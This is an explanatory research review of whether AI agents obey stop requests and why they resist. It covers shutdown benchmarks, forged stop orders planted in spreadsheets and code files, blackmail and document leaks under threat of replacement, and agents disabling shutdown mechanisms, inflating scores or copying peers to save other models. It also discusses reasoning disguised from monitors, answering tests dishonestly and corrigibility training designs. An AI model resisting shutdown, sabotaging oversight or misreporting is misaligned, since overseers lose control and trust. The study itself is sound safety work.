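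The check itself may not have caused the difference. In the runs with the check, each request also carried a line describing it as a signed order from the operator, and the model's instructions explained in advance how to respond to a shutdown. Palisade's results suggest that advance instructions alone can greatly change a model's behaviour. The runs without the check also tested only one stopping point for each combination of task and wording, instead of ten.

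The budget message again had the highest non-compliance rate, at 31% on Terminal-Bench and 21% on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 kept working after 70% of these messages, which accounts for about half of its failures there. The message included an instruction to cease all activity at once, although an agent might reasonably infer from a nearly exhausted budget that it should finish quickly.

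Agents complied most often with the message from a human overseer, failing to do so 3% of the time on Terminal-Bench and 1% on SWE-bench. With the plain request, they failed to comply 24% of the time on Terminal-Bench. A company without signatures could apparently improve compliance considerably just by stating in the request that a person has ordered the halt.

Biyani and colleagues also gave the plain request to 19 models on SWE-bench, once for each of the 50 tasks. Fifteen failed to comply on 10% of tasks or fewer. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, failed most often, at 78%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 5 failed on 44% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 never failed, so a company can't assume that one model will stop because another from the same developer does.

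### Forged stop requests

An agent that stops whenever any text tells it to is easy to sabotage. Someone wanting to delay a company's payments could hide a line in an invoice saying a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. To test for this, Biyani and colleagues placed the overseer's message inside data that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks, such as spreadsheets, program files and database results. The agents could not check a signature, and the right response was to carry on.

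Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 forged requests, and Qwen stopped for none. Biyani and colleagues point out that the models that best obeyed genuine requests were the easiest to stop with forged ones. They conclude that when agents have no check for forged requests, making them less likely to ignore genuine requests makes them more likely to obey forged ones.

That comparison uses genuine requests in all six wordings, but the forged ones all used the overseer's message. Comparing only that wording makes the trade-off look less strict:

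| Model | Genuine overseer requests it failed to obey | Forged ones it stopped for |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18% | 0 of 32 |

Five models obeyed every genuine request in this wording, but they differed widely in how often a forged one stopped them. Fable 5 stopped for 48 of 50 genuine requests and only one of 32 forged ones. It had no signature to check, but a request's location could have been a clue, since an operator would be unlikely to put an order inside a spreadsheet. The samples are small, and 20 of the 32 forgeries were in program files, where they may be easier or harder to recognise than in an invoice. A determined attacker would also write a more convincing message than the single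 fixed one used here.

One of these mistakes can do much more harm than the other. If the invoice agent wrongly stops, a clerk sees that nothing is being paid and restarts it, but if it ignores a genuine request to stop, it may go on paying a fraudster at 40 invoices an hour. For an ordinary business task, it is therefore usually better for an agent to stop first and check afterwards who sent the request. The opposite may be true of an agent that watches for fraud or intruders, since an attacker would have a strong reason to switch it off.

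### Short histories and single replies

Replaying a recording takes few resources and does no damage, but it shows only the agent's first reaction. On the benchmarks, the model gives one reply, or two if it asks for a check. An agent that issues one more command and then stops gets the same score as one that would go on for hours. The tests also don't show whether an agent that selects "stop" would stay stopped.

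The recordings are also short compared with the runs in which halting matters most. Biyani and colleagues chose SWE-chat sessions with eight to 60 tool calls, whereas the invoice run has 1,600 steps. They also excluded every session whose history had been compacted. Yue blamed compaction for her email agent losing the instruction to wait for approval, and an agent could lose its instructions about shutdowns in the same way. The SWE-chat results don't measure how often that happens.

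ShutdownMod also begins when the request arrives, so it can't detect an agent that has kept the request from being sent. An invoice agent that hid its mistakes so well that the director never thought to stop it would score as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues suggest doing as Palisade did and putting the shutdown mechanism inside the agent's environment, where the agent could tamper with it. They also note that all the tests gave the agents ordinary tasks to finish. An agent that had picked up a harmful goal during training might resist more.

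All the tasks in these experiments involved software, and none involved moving money or dealing with customers. Because the rates varied widely even among three kinds of programming work, they may not carry over to other tasks.

### Whether agents can tell that it is a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Shutdown tests are especially prone to this problem because published scenarios can end up in a model's training data, and because people seldom stop an agent with a formal announcement in ordinary work.

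Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. For the benchmarks, the average estimates were above 0.9 even before the stop request, so they had little room to rise. For SWE-chat, which contains real work, the average rose from 0.43 before the request to 0.79 once the transcript included the request and the agent's reply.

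The two models' estimate of 0.79 for the SWE-chat tests was close to the average of 0.81 they gave to transcripts of real use, so by that standard the tests looked about as realistic as real use. Later requests looked more natural, perhaps because more genuine work came before them. These estimates come from outside judges, and the agents under test may have judged the transcripts differently.

Four models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) never postponed stopping, refused to stop or carried on working in about 12,000 SWE-chat tests. This is some evidence that their low rates on the benchmarks were not just due to the tests being obvious. The evidence is weaker because the instructions included rules for handling shutdowns, which few companies give their agents.

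Anthropic found that in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The share rose sharply in scenarios about shutdown resistance, so a model's good behaviour in those scenarios is weaker evidence than the same behaviour in other tests.

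Anthropic has since used a stricter measure of evaluation awareness, which counts a transcript only if signs of that awareness inside the model are connected to something the model chose to do. By this measure, the figure was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). These percentages cover Anthropic's automated behavioural tests in general, not stop requests in particular.

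The news site Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also unusually aware of being tested and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. If so, the reasons it gives for not stopping would be even less trustworthy than those given by the models in ShutdownMod. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures in its tests does not establish the model's reliability in other settings.

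None of this shows whether suspecting a test makes a model more or less likely to stop when told to. An agent might stop because it expects someone to grade its obedience, or carry on because it thinks nothing real depends on stopping. As cheema complains, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Researchers could measure it by sending the same model the same stop request in work that looks real and in work that looks staged, with the same instructions and scoring in both.

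## What explains the failures to stop?

If the invoice agent went on paying suppliers after the finance director had told it to stop, the company would want to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and each predicts something different about when an agent will resist:

| Explanation | What should increase resistance | What should reduce it |
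|---|---|---|
| A drive to survive | A permanent shutdown instead of a pause | Very little, since the agent would resist even with no work left |
| Commitment to the unfinished task | A halt that leaves the task undone | Letting the agent finish first, or assuring it that someone else will |
| Unclear priority between instructions | Orders to finish the task and to allow a halt, with no ranking | A sentence saying which comes first |
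| Awareness of being tested | Signs that the halt is a puzzle to solve | Signs that someone is grading obedience |

A drive to survive here means only an agent's tendency to protect its own operation whatever its task, whether or not any feeling causes that tendency. More than one explanation can apply to the same agent.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt Palisade's shutdown test, which uses a series of maths problems, to see which explanation fitted the failures to stop. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to submit all its answers at the end, so obeying meant fetching the problem that triggered the shutdown and losing the chance to submit anything.

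The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times and varied what the agent knew:

| What the researchers told the agent | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
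| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown order came after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

In 500 runs, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid the shutdown under either version of the priority instruction. They also complied every time the order came after the task.

In the DeepMind runs, the team counted any action except immediately fetching the next problem as non-compliance, so an agent that looked at a file and then obeyed still failed. The 7% figure therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Most of the other actions were attempts to submit early, save results or read the relevant files, though a few runs with the advance warning included attempts to disable the shutdown script. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and its rate for the same model was far lower.

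Whenever the model failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to complete its work, or at least not lose its progress. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained this behaviour better than a survival drive did. They called the behaviour a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, and said it gave little evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

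The DeepMind team did not claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and thought that resistance might reappear in a modified test or a larger sample. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own environment, it worked less well. The team took this as further evidence that small changes in a prompt have large effects, and said its results did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

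The test that threatened to wipe the model is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it looks. The researchers added the threat only to the prompt that already gave the shutdown priority, where resistance had fallen to zero. The result rules out a drive strong enough to override a direct order, but a weaker one could have gone unnoticed. The runs in the final row of the table are more informative because they had no priority rule, and the agent still obeyed once its work was done. That result fits both commitment to the task and unclear priorities, since an agent that has finished its task no longer has to choose between the task and the shutdown.

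### Misreading or instrumental reasoning?

The study led to a dispute over whether those two explanations differ. A critic accepted the data but objected to the word "ambiguity". In the critic's view, the model had reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, as instrumental convergence predicts, and it obeyed the clearer prompt because, at least for now, it gave more weight to explicit instructions than to that reasoning.

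One of the researchers replied that the reasoning has a narrow form, in which an agent resists because the shutdown would stop its current task, and a general form, in which training has left the model inclined to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher argued that the narrow form is enough to explain every result, so the experiment gives no evidence of the general one.

The critic thought the general form could simply be the narrow one repeated. If staying on is useful for almost any task, an agent can rediscover this in each new session and resist being stopped each time, without having any lasting goal. The researcher saw this as the crux. If developers can set an agent's goals in each session, they can also give it overriding rules, such as never doing anything its creators would disapprove of if they knew everything about it. The researcher expected better models to understand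 such rules better. The critic expected training on long tasks to strengthen the instrumental reasoning, and doubted that developers could keep writing a rule for each harmful action this reasoning could lead to.

Both expect an agent to work around obstacles by default, and both accept that adding a sentence to the prompt fixed the problem in this test. They disagree about whether a general instruction would also cover actions that nobody thought to list. The experiment can't settle that, because the successful prompt addressed the specific action being tested. A sentence giving stop requests priority might well make the invoice agent obey them, but it might not prevent an agent from sending the finance director reassuring reports so that no request ever comes.

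### Forbidden shortcuts in ordinary work

A broader experiment supports the idea that agents break rules mainly to get a task done. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, such as submitting analyses before a machine is switched off or keeping a service running within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules forbade in most versions. Shortcuts included tampering with a shutdown control and taking credits from another team's budget.

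Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did it. The researchers changed one feature of the tasks at a time:

| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official procedure can't complete the task | +15.7 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague about the shortcut | +4.8 |
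| Success is described as critical | 0 |
| An existential threat to the agent is added to the critical task | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

Commitment to the task predicts the results in the first and last rows, and unclear instructions predict the result in the third. A survival drive predicts a rise when the agent's existence is at stake, but no rise occurred. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found that in 74 of the 83 shortcut runs they could confirm from the transcripts, the agent had tried the official procedure first, so the shortcut was usually a fallback after that procedure failed. In one budget task, GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the work incomplete.

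Several of the shortcuts are unrelated to being halted, so 5.1% is not a rate of shutdown resistance. The result with the blocked procedure also depends on the design of these tasks, because an agent could finish them only if the environment gave it the means to break the rule.

A small follow-up bears on the dispute about instructions. When the official procedure was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three tasks with the highest shortcut rates. Reminding the models of the policy reduced that to four of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was blocked.

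### When the agent's own future is at stake

Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests, published in 2025, are the best-known evidence that a threat to an agent can be enough to make it act harmfully. The tests put models in charge of tasks at a fictional company, where they came across emails about a plan to replace them. Some models responded with blackmail. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tests separated two triggers, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the agent's goal and the company's new direction. Either alone was enough to produce harmful actions, and the conflict led some models to leak confidential documents. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced blackmail but did not prevent it.

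Later work has weakened the case that this was a survival drive. Another group repeated the tests on five newer models, with ten runs of each combination of model, scenario and goal. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, even under the original instructions. For the other models, warnings and threats had little effect, but an explicit ranking of priorities worked better the more specific it was. Google DeepMind reported in March 2026 that blackmail and sabotage in earlier tests came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the risk fell to almost nothing without that language, and that companies' real prompts hardly ever contain it.

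The SurvAIval experiments are designed to separate an agent's concern for itself from its concern for its work. In 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a successor or give up some of its access. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

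That overall figure covers a broad range of behavior. It includes agents that protested and then complied, and agents that handed the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases. Handing the decision back may be sensible. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful than the total.

In 12 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode that kept the agent's data. The share of conversations in which the agent resisted and the needed outcome never happened fell from 24% to 12%. Cases where the agent cited its own fate fell from 10% of conversations to 3%, while cases where it cited the task stayed at 12%. Assuring the agent that the work would go on without it roughly halved the cases where it cited the task but did not change the number where it cited its own fate.

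The researchers also compared pairs of scenarios in which the agent made the same decision but somebody or something else bore the cost:

| Decision | Resistance in one version | Resistance in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling transcripts honestly to train a deception detector | 21% if the detector will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or an employee |
| Answering a knowledge test honestly | 24% if a high score means deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
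| Deleting its own memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | 10% if it holds no such notes |
| Marking a service for removal in a cost cut | 64% if the service is an ordinary tool | 51% if it is the agent |

The results in the first two rows are hard to explain unless agents have some tendency to protect themselves. In the memory scenario, agents protected other people, although telling the person about the notes would have been enough. In the cost-cutting scenario, agents protected a tool at least as often as themselves (the difference could be chance), so much of the apparent self-preservation there may be a reluctance to remove anything useful.

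These findings and DeepMind's can both be true. The DeepMind agent had an order that took priority over everything else, and the threat of being wiped made no difference. In SurvAIval, the person leaves the decision to the agent and then stays silent. A mild preference for continuing to exist could affect what the agent does in SurvAIval but not in DeepMind's test. If so, the finance director would do better to tell the invoice agent to stop, rather than ask whether it should, and to say that a clerk will pay the remaining 183 invoices.

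Agents' own explanations are only a rough guide to why they fail to stop. Biyani and colleagues found that agents ignoring a stop request often said that the task came first or that the request looked suspicious. In SurvAIval, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b resisted in 79 conversations for which its private reasoning was available. In 35 of them, that reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17.

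### Protecting other agents

Commitment to the assigned task can't easily explain an agent that sabotages its task to save another agent. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested for this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). The agent worked at a fictional AI company, where it had to evaluate another model or manage the files that contained it, and doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. The agent learned from documents or a memory summary that it had worked with the other model before, but nobody told it to protect anything.

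All eight models tested sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down, by inflating scores, disabling shutdown mechanisms or copying that model elsewhere. Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more open and refused to go along, saying the shutdown was unethical. The models protected cooperative partners more strongly, but still protected uncooperative ones to some extent.

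The presence of another model also made agents protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when it had a partner and 1% when it didn't. In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a rise from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The Berkeley and Santa Cruz researchers do not know the cause. They suggest it could be role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, an idea of harm applied too broadly, or a genuine motive to preserve. Fortune (2026) quotes them speculating about "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents", or even solidarity among AIs.

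A replication makes solidarity among models a less likely explanation. It confirmed that agents favour partners they have worked well with. It then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation, and the four models tested protected the employee about as much. A general reluctance to give evaluations that harm someone would explain both results without any special loyalty to machines. The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the effect. Gemini 3 Flash's results in the replication differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different figures when they ran that model again.

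The practical problem is the same whatever the motive. If the company asks the invoice agent which of the four sub-agents it supervises should be shut down for making mistakes, the agent might understate the mistakes of all four.

ZUERST!'s *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre Abschaltung* (2026), an article in a partisan German magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers at Stuttgart and Oxford put several agents together with no task that a shutdown would endanger. Agents still sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 38.3% of test runs, sometimes together. Sabotage was more common with more agents and with more permanent shutdowns. It was less common when the researchers presented the shutdown as routine or explicitly banned sabotage, though the ban did not end it. One agent called another's shutdown "murder". The researchers attribute the behaviour to learned patterns, not consciousness.

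If that account is accurate, it is the strongest evidence here against explaining every failure by unfinished work or conflicting instructions. But the magazine doesn't name the models or give rates for the separate conditions. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026), which introduces an interview with one of the researchers, gives the headline figure as 38% of agents sabotaging their shutdown, which is different from sabotage in 38% of runs. If a run counts whenever any agent interferes, four agents that each did so independently 11.4% of the time would produce sabotage in about 38% of runs. For the same reason, sabotage would be more frequent in larger groups even if no agent influenced another.

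### Does the agent think it is a test?

Gemini's reasoning in the DeepMind runs often treated the shutdown notice as a possible trick. In 33% of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the notice was part of the real challenge. That share was 89% when Gemini had received the advance warning. Some of its resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve what it took to be the puzzle.

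In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real (55.1% of runs) than when it said it was being evaluated (6.5%), according to Zhang and colleagues. These groups depend on what the model said rather than on random assignment, so other differences between the runs could explain part of the gap.

Telling models that they are in a test has had smaller effects. It reduced harmful behaviour only slightly in the repeat of Anthropic's tests, and in SurvAIval it lowered resistance from 68% to 60%. Two of the models in SurvAIval, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote that they were probably in a test in at least 95% of the conversations with saved reasoning, and still resisted in 29% and 48% of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 transcripts in which the agent clearly remarked on being tested. The agent took no shortcut in ten of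 those, so the remarks can't explain the 86 cases where agents did. These counts would all miss awareness that models didn't put in writing. What the models did write suggests that awareness can raise or lower the rates but isn't the main cause.

### What reinforcement learning contributes

Each explanation leaves open where the behaviour comes from. The critic of the DeepMind study predicted that reinforcement learning on long tasks would strengthen the behaviour. The natural test is to give one model the same stop requests before and after outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final result. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

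The closest evidence comes from part of the replication of the Berkeley and Santa Cruz work, which tested Ai2's small open model Olmo 3 7B at three stages of training: after learning from example responses, after learning from pairs of better and worse responses, and in its final form, after reinforcement learning. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour to protect another model was 16.3% at the first stage, 17.5% at the second and 15.1% at the third. The mix changed more than the total, with copying the other model falling from 9.1% to 2.8% between the first and last stages, and behaving well only under supervision rising from 0.7% to 5.0%.

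This gives no sign that the final stage made the model more protective, but only one small model was tested, and the test concerned another model's shutdown. Olmo's training was also very different from hours of agent work rewarded only for finishing. Comparing products doesn't help much either. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted in 61% of SurvAIval conversations and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, but the two differ in size and probably in much of their training.

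A better experiment would train copies of one open model on long tasks under different reward rules. One copy might earn points only for finishing, while another might also keep credit for the work it did before someone stopped it. If the incentive explanation is right, the first copy should continue after stop requests more often than the second. If both continued equally often, the cause would more likely lie elsewhere in training, for example in human writing about machines that refuse to be switched off.

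## What would make an agent accept a halt?

If training teaches agents to avoid halts, developers could begin by changing how they score interrupted training runs. More ambitious proposals change the agent's goal so that it has no reason to resist a halt, even when it expects one. AI companies also write rules about shutdown for their models to learn.

### Scoring a halted training run

Suppose a developer trains the next version of the invoice agent by reinforcement learning, with a quarter of a point for each invoice, or 100 points for all 400. In some training runs, the agent reports suspicious invoices to the finance director, who halts half of those runs at invoice 217 to investigate. In the other runs, the agent keeps quiet and nobody halts it, but it loses 10 points for paying invoices it should have reported. Which habit the training strengthens depends on how the developer scores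 a halted run:

| What counts in a halted run | Score of a halted run | Average for reporting | Average for keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the run failed | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| The invoices already paid | 54.25 | 77.1 | 90 |
| The invoices already paid, plus the expected value of the rest | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Scoring halted runs as failures teaches the agent to hide problems from the director. Counting only the paid invoices has the same effect, because the agent still loses the points for the other 183. Reporting a problem scores higher than hiding it only if the developer adds the 45.75 points that the agent could have expected to earn from those invoices.

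Programmers distinguish termination, when a run has really ended, from truncation, when something cuts it short. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface between agents and their training environments, gives the example of a racing game. If the race ends after a set number of laps, the agent should learn to drive a race of that length. If training stops there to save time, the agent should learn to drive as though the race continues.

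The difference comes down to one term in the update. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent's estimate of the step's value moves towards one of two targets:

- r, if the run has really ended
- r + γv(s′), if something cut it short

Here v(s′) is the agent's estimate of the reward it would still have collected from s′, and γ is the discount factor. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated hopping robot in runs of only 200 steps. When they used the second target for runs that hit the limit, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps.

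*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows what can happen without the extra term. In one experiment, an agent had to land a simulated spacecraft, and a supervisor could trigger an emergency stop. The researchers attached no penalty to the stops but scored each one as a real ending. Because a run that ended early could collect no further reward, the agent still learned to avoid stops, and its rate of successful landings collapsed. The researchers' method instead scores stops as truncations. It keeps an explicit penalty for each stop so that the agent learns from the supervisor, but a developer who wanted an indifferent agent could set that penalty to zero.

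Developers of language-model agents often cannot add the missing term, because many of their training methods don't estimate future reward. These methods instead compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose three runs finish with 100 points each and the developer gives a halted fourth run zero. The halted run scored below the others, so training makes everything the agent did in it less likely, including its report to the director.

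If the developer left the halted run out of the update but kept its zero in the comparison, each finished run would be 33 points above the average of the other three. Training would then strengthen whatever the agent did in those runs, which might include keeping quiet. The halted run has no effect only if the developer leaves it out of both the update and the comparison.

Published methods use all three approaches, but for runs that hit a limit or a technical fault, not for runs that a person halted. *Maco-RL* (2026) gives over-long runs on one group of tasks a score of zero and trains on them, but leaves runs with infrastructure failures out of both the update and the comparison. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) uses runs that exceed their limits in the comparison but not in the update. If a developer handled halts this way, what the agent learned from the director's halt could depend on whether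 the software had logged it as a timeout or as a fault.

Excluding runs can also leave too little data for training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in which many good attempts hit the length limit. Leaving them out discarded most of the data, and the model stopped improving.

Adding the expected value of the unfinished work to a halted run's score works only if the estimate is accurate. If the estimate puts the remaining invoices at 60 points instead of 45.75, a halted run scores 114.25 instead of 100, and the agent learns to provoke halts by alarming the director. If the director halted the run because the agent was paying a fraudster, the agent might get credit for fraudulent payments it had yet to make. Better scoring also changes only what training teaches about halts, so an agent that has learned to care about finishing could still work out that a halt would keep it from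 finishing.

### Compensation for stopping

Utility indifference builds a similar credit into the agent's goal. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. It would have no reason to if the explosion made no difference to its goal.

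The agent becomes indifferent because it receives compensation for stopping. Let U_X be its score for an outcome if nobody orders a shutdown, and U_Y its score if somebody does. In the version described by a LessWrong article, also called *Utility indifference*, a shutdown order gives the agent U_Y plus this offset:

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y]

Each term is the highest score the agent could expect under that goal. Suppose the invoice agent expects 100 points if it continues, and the best orderly shutdown is worth 10. The offset is 90, so the agent expects 100 either way. If a fault at the bank cuts the value of continuing to 70, the offset falls to 60 and the agent expects 70 either way. A fixed shutdown reward does not adjust like this, and Soares and colleagues proved that it can lead to manipulation. With the offset, an agent that could give up 5 points to send reassuring reports and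 prevent a shutdown order has nothing to gain from sending them.

The LessWrong article describes this version as flawed, citing an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The offset is suspect because it subtracts the value of the shutdown goal. If the invoice agent could make an orderly shutdown look worth 2 points when it was worth 10, the offset would rise to 98 and the agent would get 108.

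The effect of the agent's compensation also depends on when it is set. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that if the compensation equals what the agent could expect once it is already facing the button, the agent may still prefer to avoid places where it would face one, or to turn itself into an agent without a button. The compensation could instead match what the agent could expect by avoiding the shutdown altogether.

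An agent that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to protect its stop button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) designs an agent that makes cars and is indifferent to pressing or disabling its stop button. The remedy is to build the button so that interfering with it takes a lot of resources, which the agent would rather use to make cars. Designers could also penalise the agent whenever an object comes too close to its computing hardware.

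*Human Control* (2023) adds that indifferent agents do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may therefore create sub-agents that ignore it. For example, an invoice agent might stop willingly but leave its four sub-agents making payments.

### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused

Hudson proposes a method called the corrigibility transformation. It first gives the agent a way to refuse any halt without penalty, so the agent has no reason to prevent halts in other ways. The developer then scores every action by the reward the agent would expect if it refused, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent considers only the score for its current action.

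Suppose the invoice agent earns 100 points for finishing and nothing otherwise, and the director halts half the runs. The agent can also spend 5 points on disabling the stop command. With a bonus of 1 point, the scores change as follows:

| Choice | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and refuse any halt | 100 | 100 |
| Work, and accept any halt | 50 | 101 |
| Disable the stop command, and refuse any halt | 95 | 95 |
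| Disable the stop command, and accept any halt | 95 | 96 |

With these scores, the agent's best choice is to do the work and accept a halt if one comes. Agents trained with them showed the intended behaviour at a high rate on Hudson's off-switch grid, where standard training almost never produced it.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, using prompts alone. The models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found a plan to cheat. Models that knew they could disable the monitor did so in 73% of attempts, but in only 1% when the prompt gave them the transformed goal. That goal also nearly eliminated efforts to disguise their reasoning, down from 17% of attempts. The models were no less likely to cheat, and still did so about 90% of the time, but they were more open about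 their plans and easier to stop.

The method depends on good predictions of each action's value. It also does not discourage the agent from preventing a halt when it can do so without giving anything up, so Hudson advises designing the stop mechanism so that the agent must give up at least a little to disrupt it.

### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* describes an agent that has a reason to keep its off switch, whereas an indifferent agent only tolerates one. The agent wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

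Suppose the invoice agent is about to pay a supplier whose bank details have changed. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the change is genuine, which would make the payment worth 10 points to the company, and a 20% chance of fraud, which would cost 30. Its three options have these values:

- Paying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 points.
- Switching itself off is worth nothing.
- Asking the director, who would approve a genuine payment and stop a fraudulent one, is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 points.

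The agent gains 6 points by giving the director the chance to stop it. If the director always decides correctly, this gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent treats a halt by the director as information about the action, which a power cut would not provide.

But people make mistakes. If the director judges correctly with probability q, asking is worth 8q − 6(1 − q) points, which beats paying at once only if q is above 57%. If the agent is 98% sure the change is genuine, asking is better only if the director is right more than 94% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a confident agent should sometimes not defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. But a confident agent can be wrong, and by this reasoning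 it would override a director who had noticed its mistake.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines cases where the person and the agent have different information. The agent can still always defer to a fully informed, rational person. But it has no incentive to defer if it sees everything the person sees, as the invoice agent might if it could read all the director's emails and bank records. Giving the person more information, or the agent less, can make the agent less willing to defer.

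The most serious difficulty is the assumption that the agent already wants what the person wants. Hudson calls this a difficult open problem. An agent that cares only about paying invoices learns nothing useful from the director's objection and has no reason to ask for it.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if the developers have given the agent the wrong goals. The agent should have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, it would rather pay 200 invoices than 150 in a five-hour run, and 400 rather than 350 in a ten-hour run. But it should have no preference between a five-hour run and a ten-hour run, whatever it achieves in each.

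Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that was indifferent between the two runs would choose the longer one if somebody added an invoice to it, whereas Thornley's agent would still choose at random. Thornley's second theorem doesn't apply to an agent with such gaps, because the theorem assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward for training such agents called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent repeats the same task many times and cannot tell from its surroundings which length it chose before. In run i, it receives:

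λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the agent's score in the task, m is the best possible score for the length it chose, k is the number of lengths available and n is how often it has already chosen that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and the invoice agent can stop after five hours or ten. If its first two runs lasted ten hours, a perfect third run earns 0.9 points if it lasts ten hours and 1.11 points if it lasts five. Over 32 perfect runs, always choosing the same length earns about 16 points, while choosing the length by coin toss each time earns about 33 on average. A perfect five-hour run counts as much as a perfect ten-hour one because the formula divides each run's score by the best possible score for its length.

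Choosing a length at random is not useful in itself. But Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent with these preferences is also neutral, meaning that it never accepts worse results at each possible length just to make one length more likely. Resisting a halt usually makes results worse at each length, so a neutral agent would not resist.

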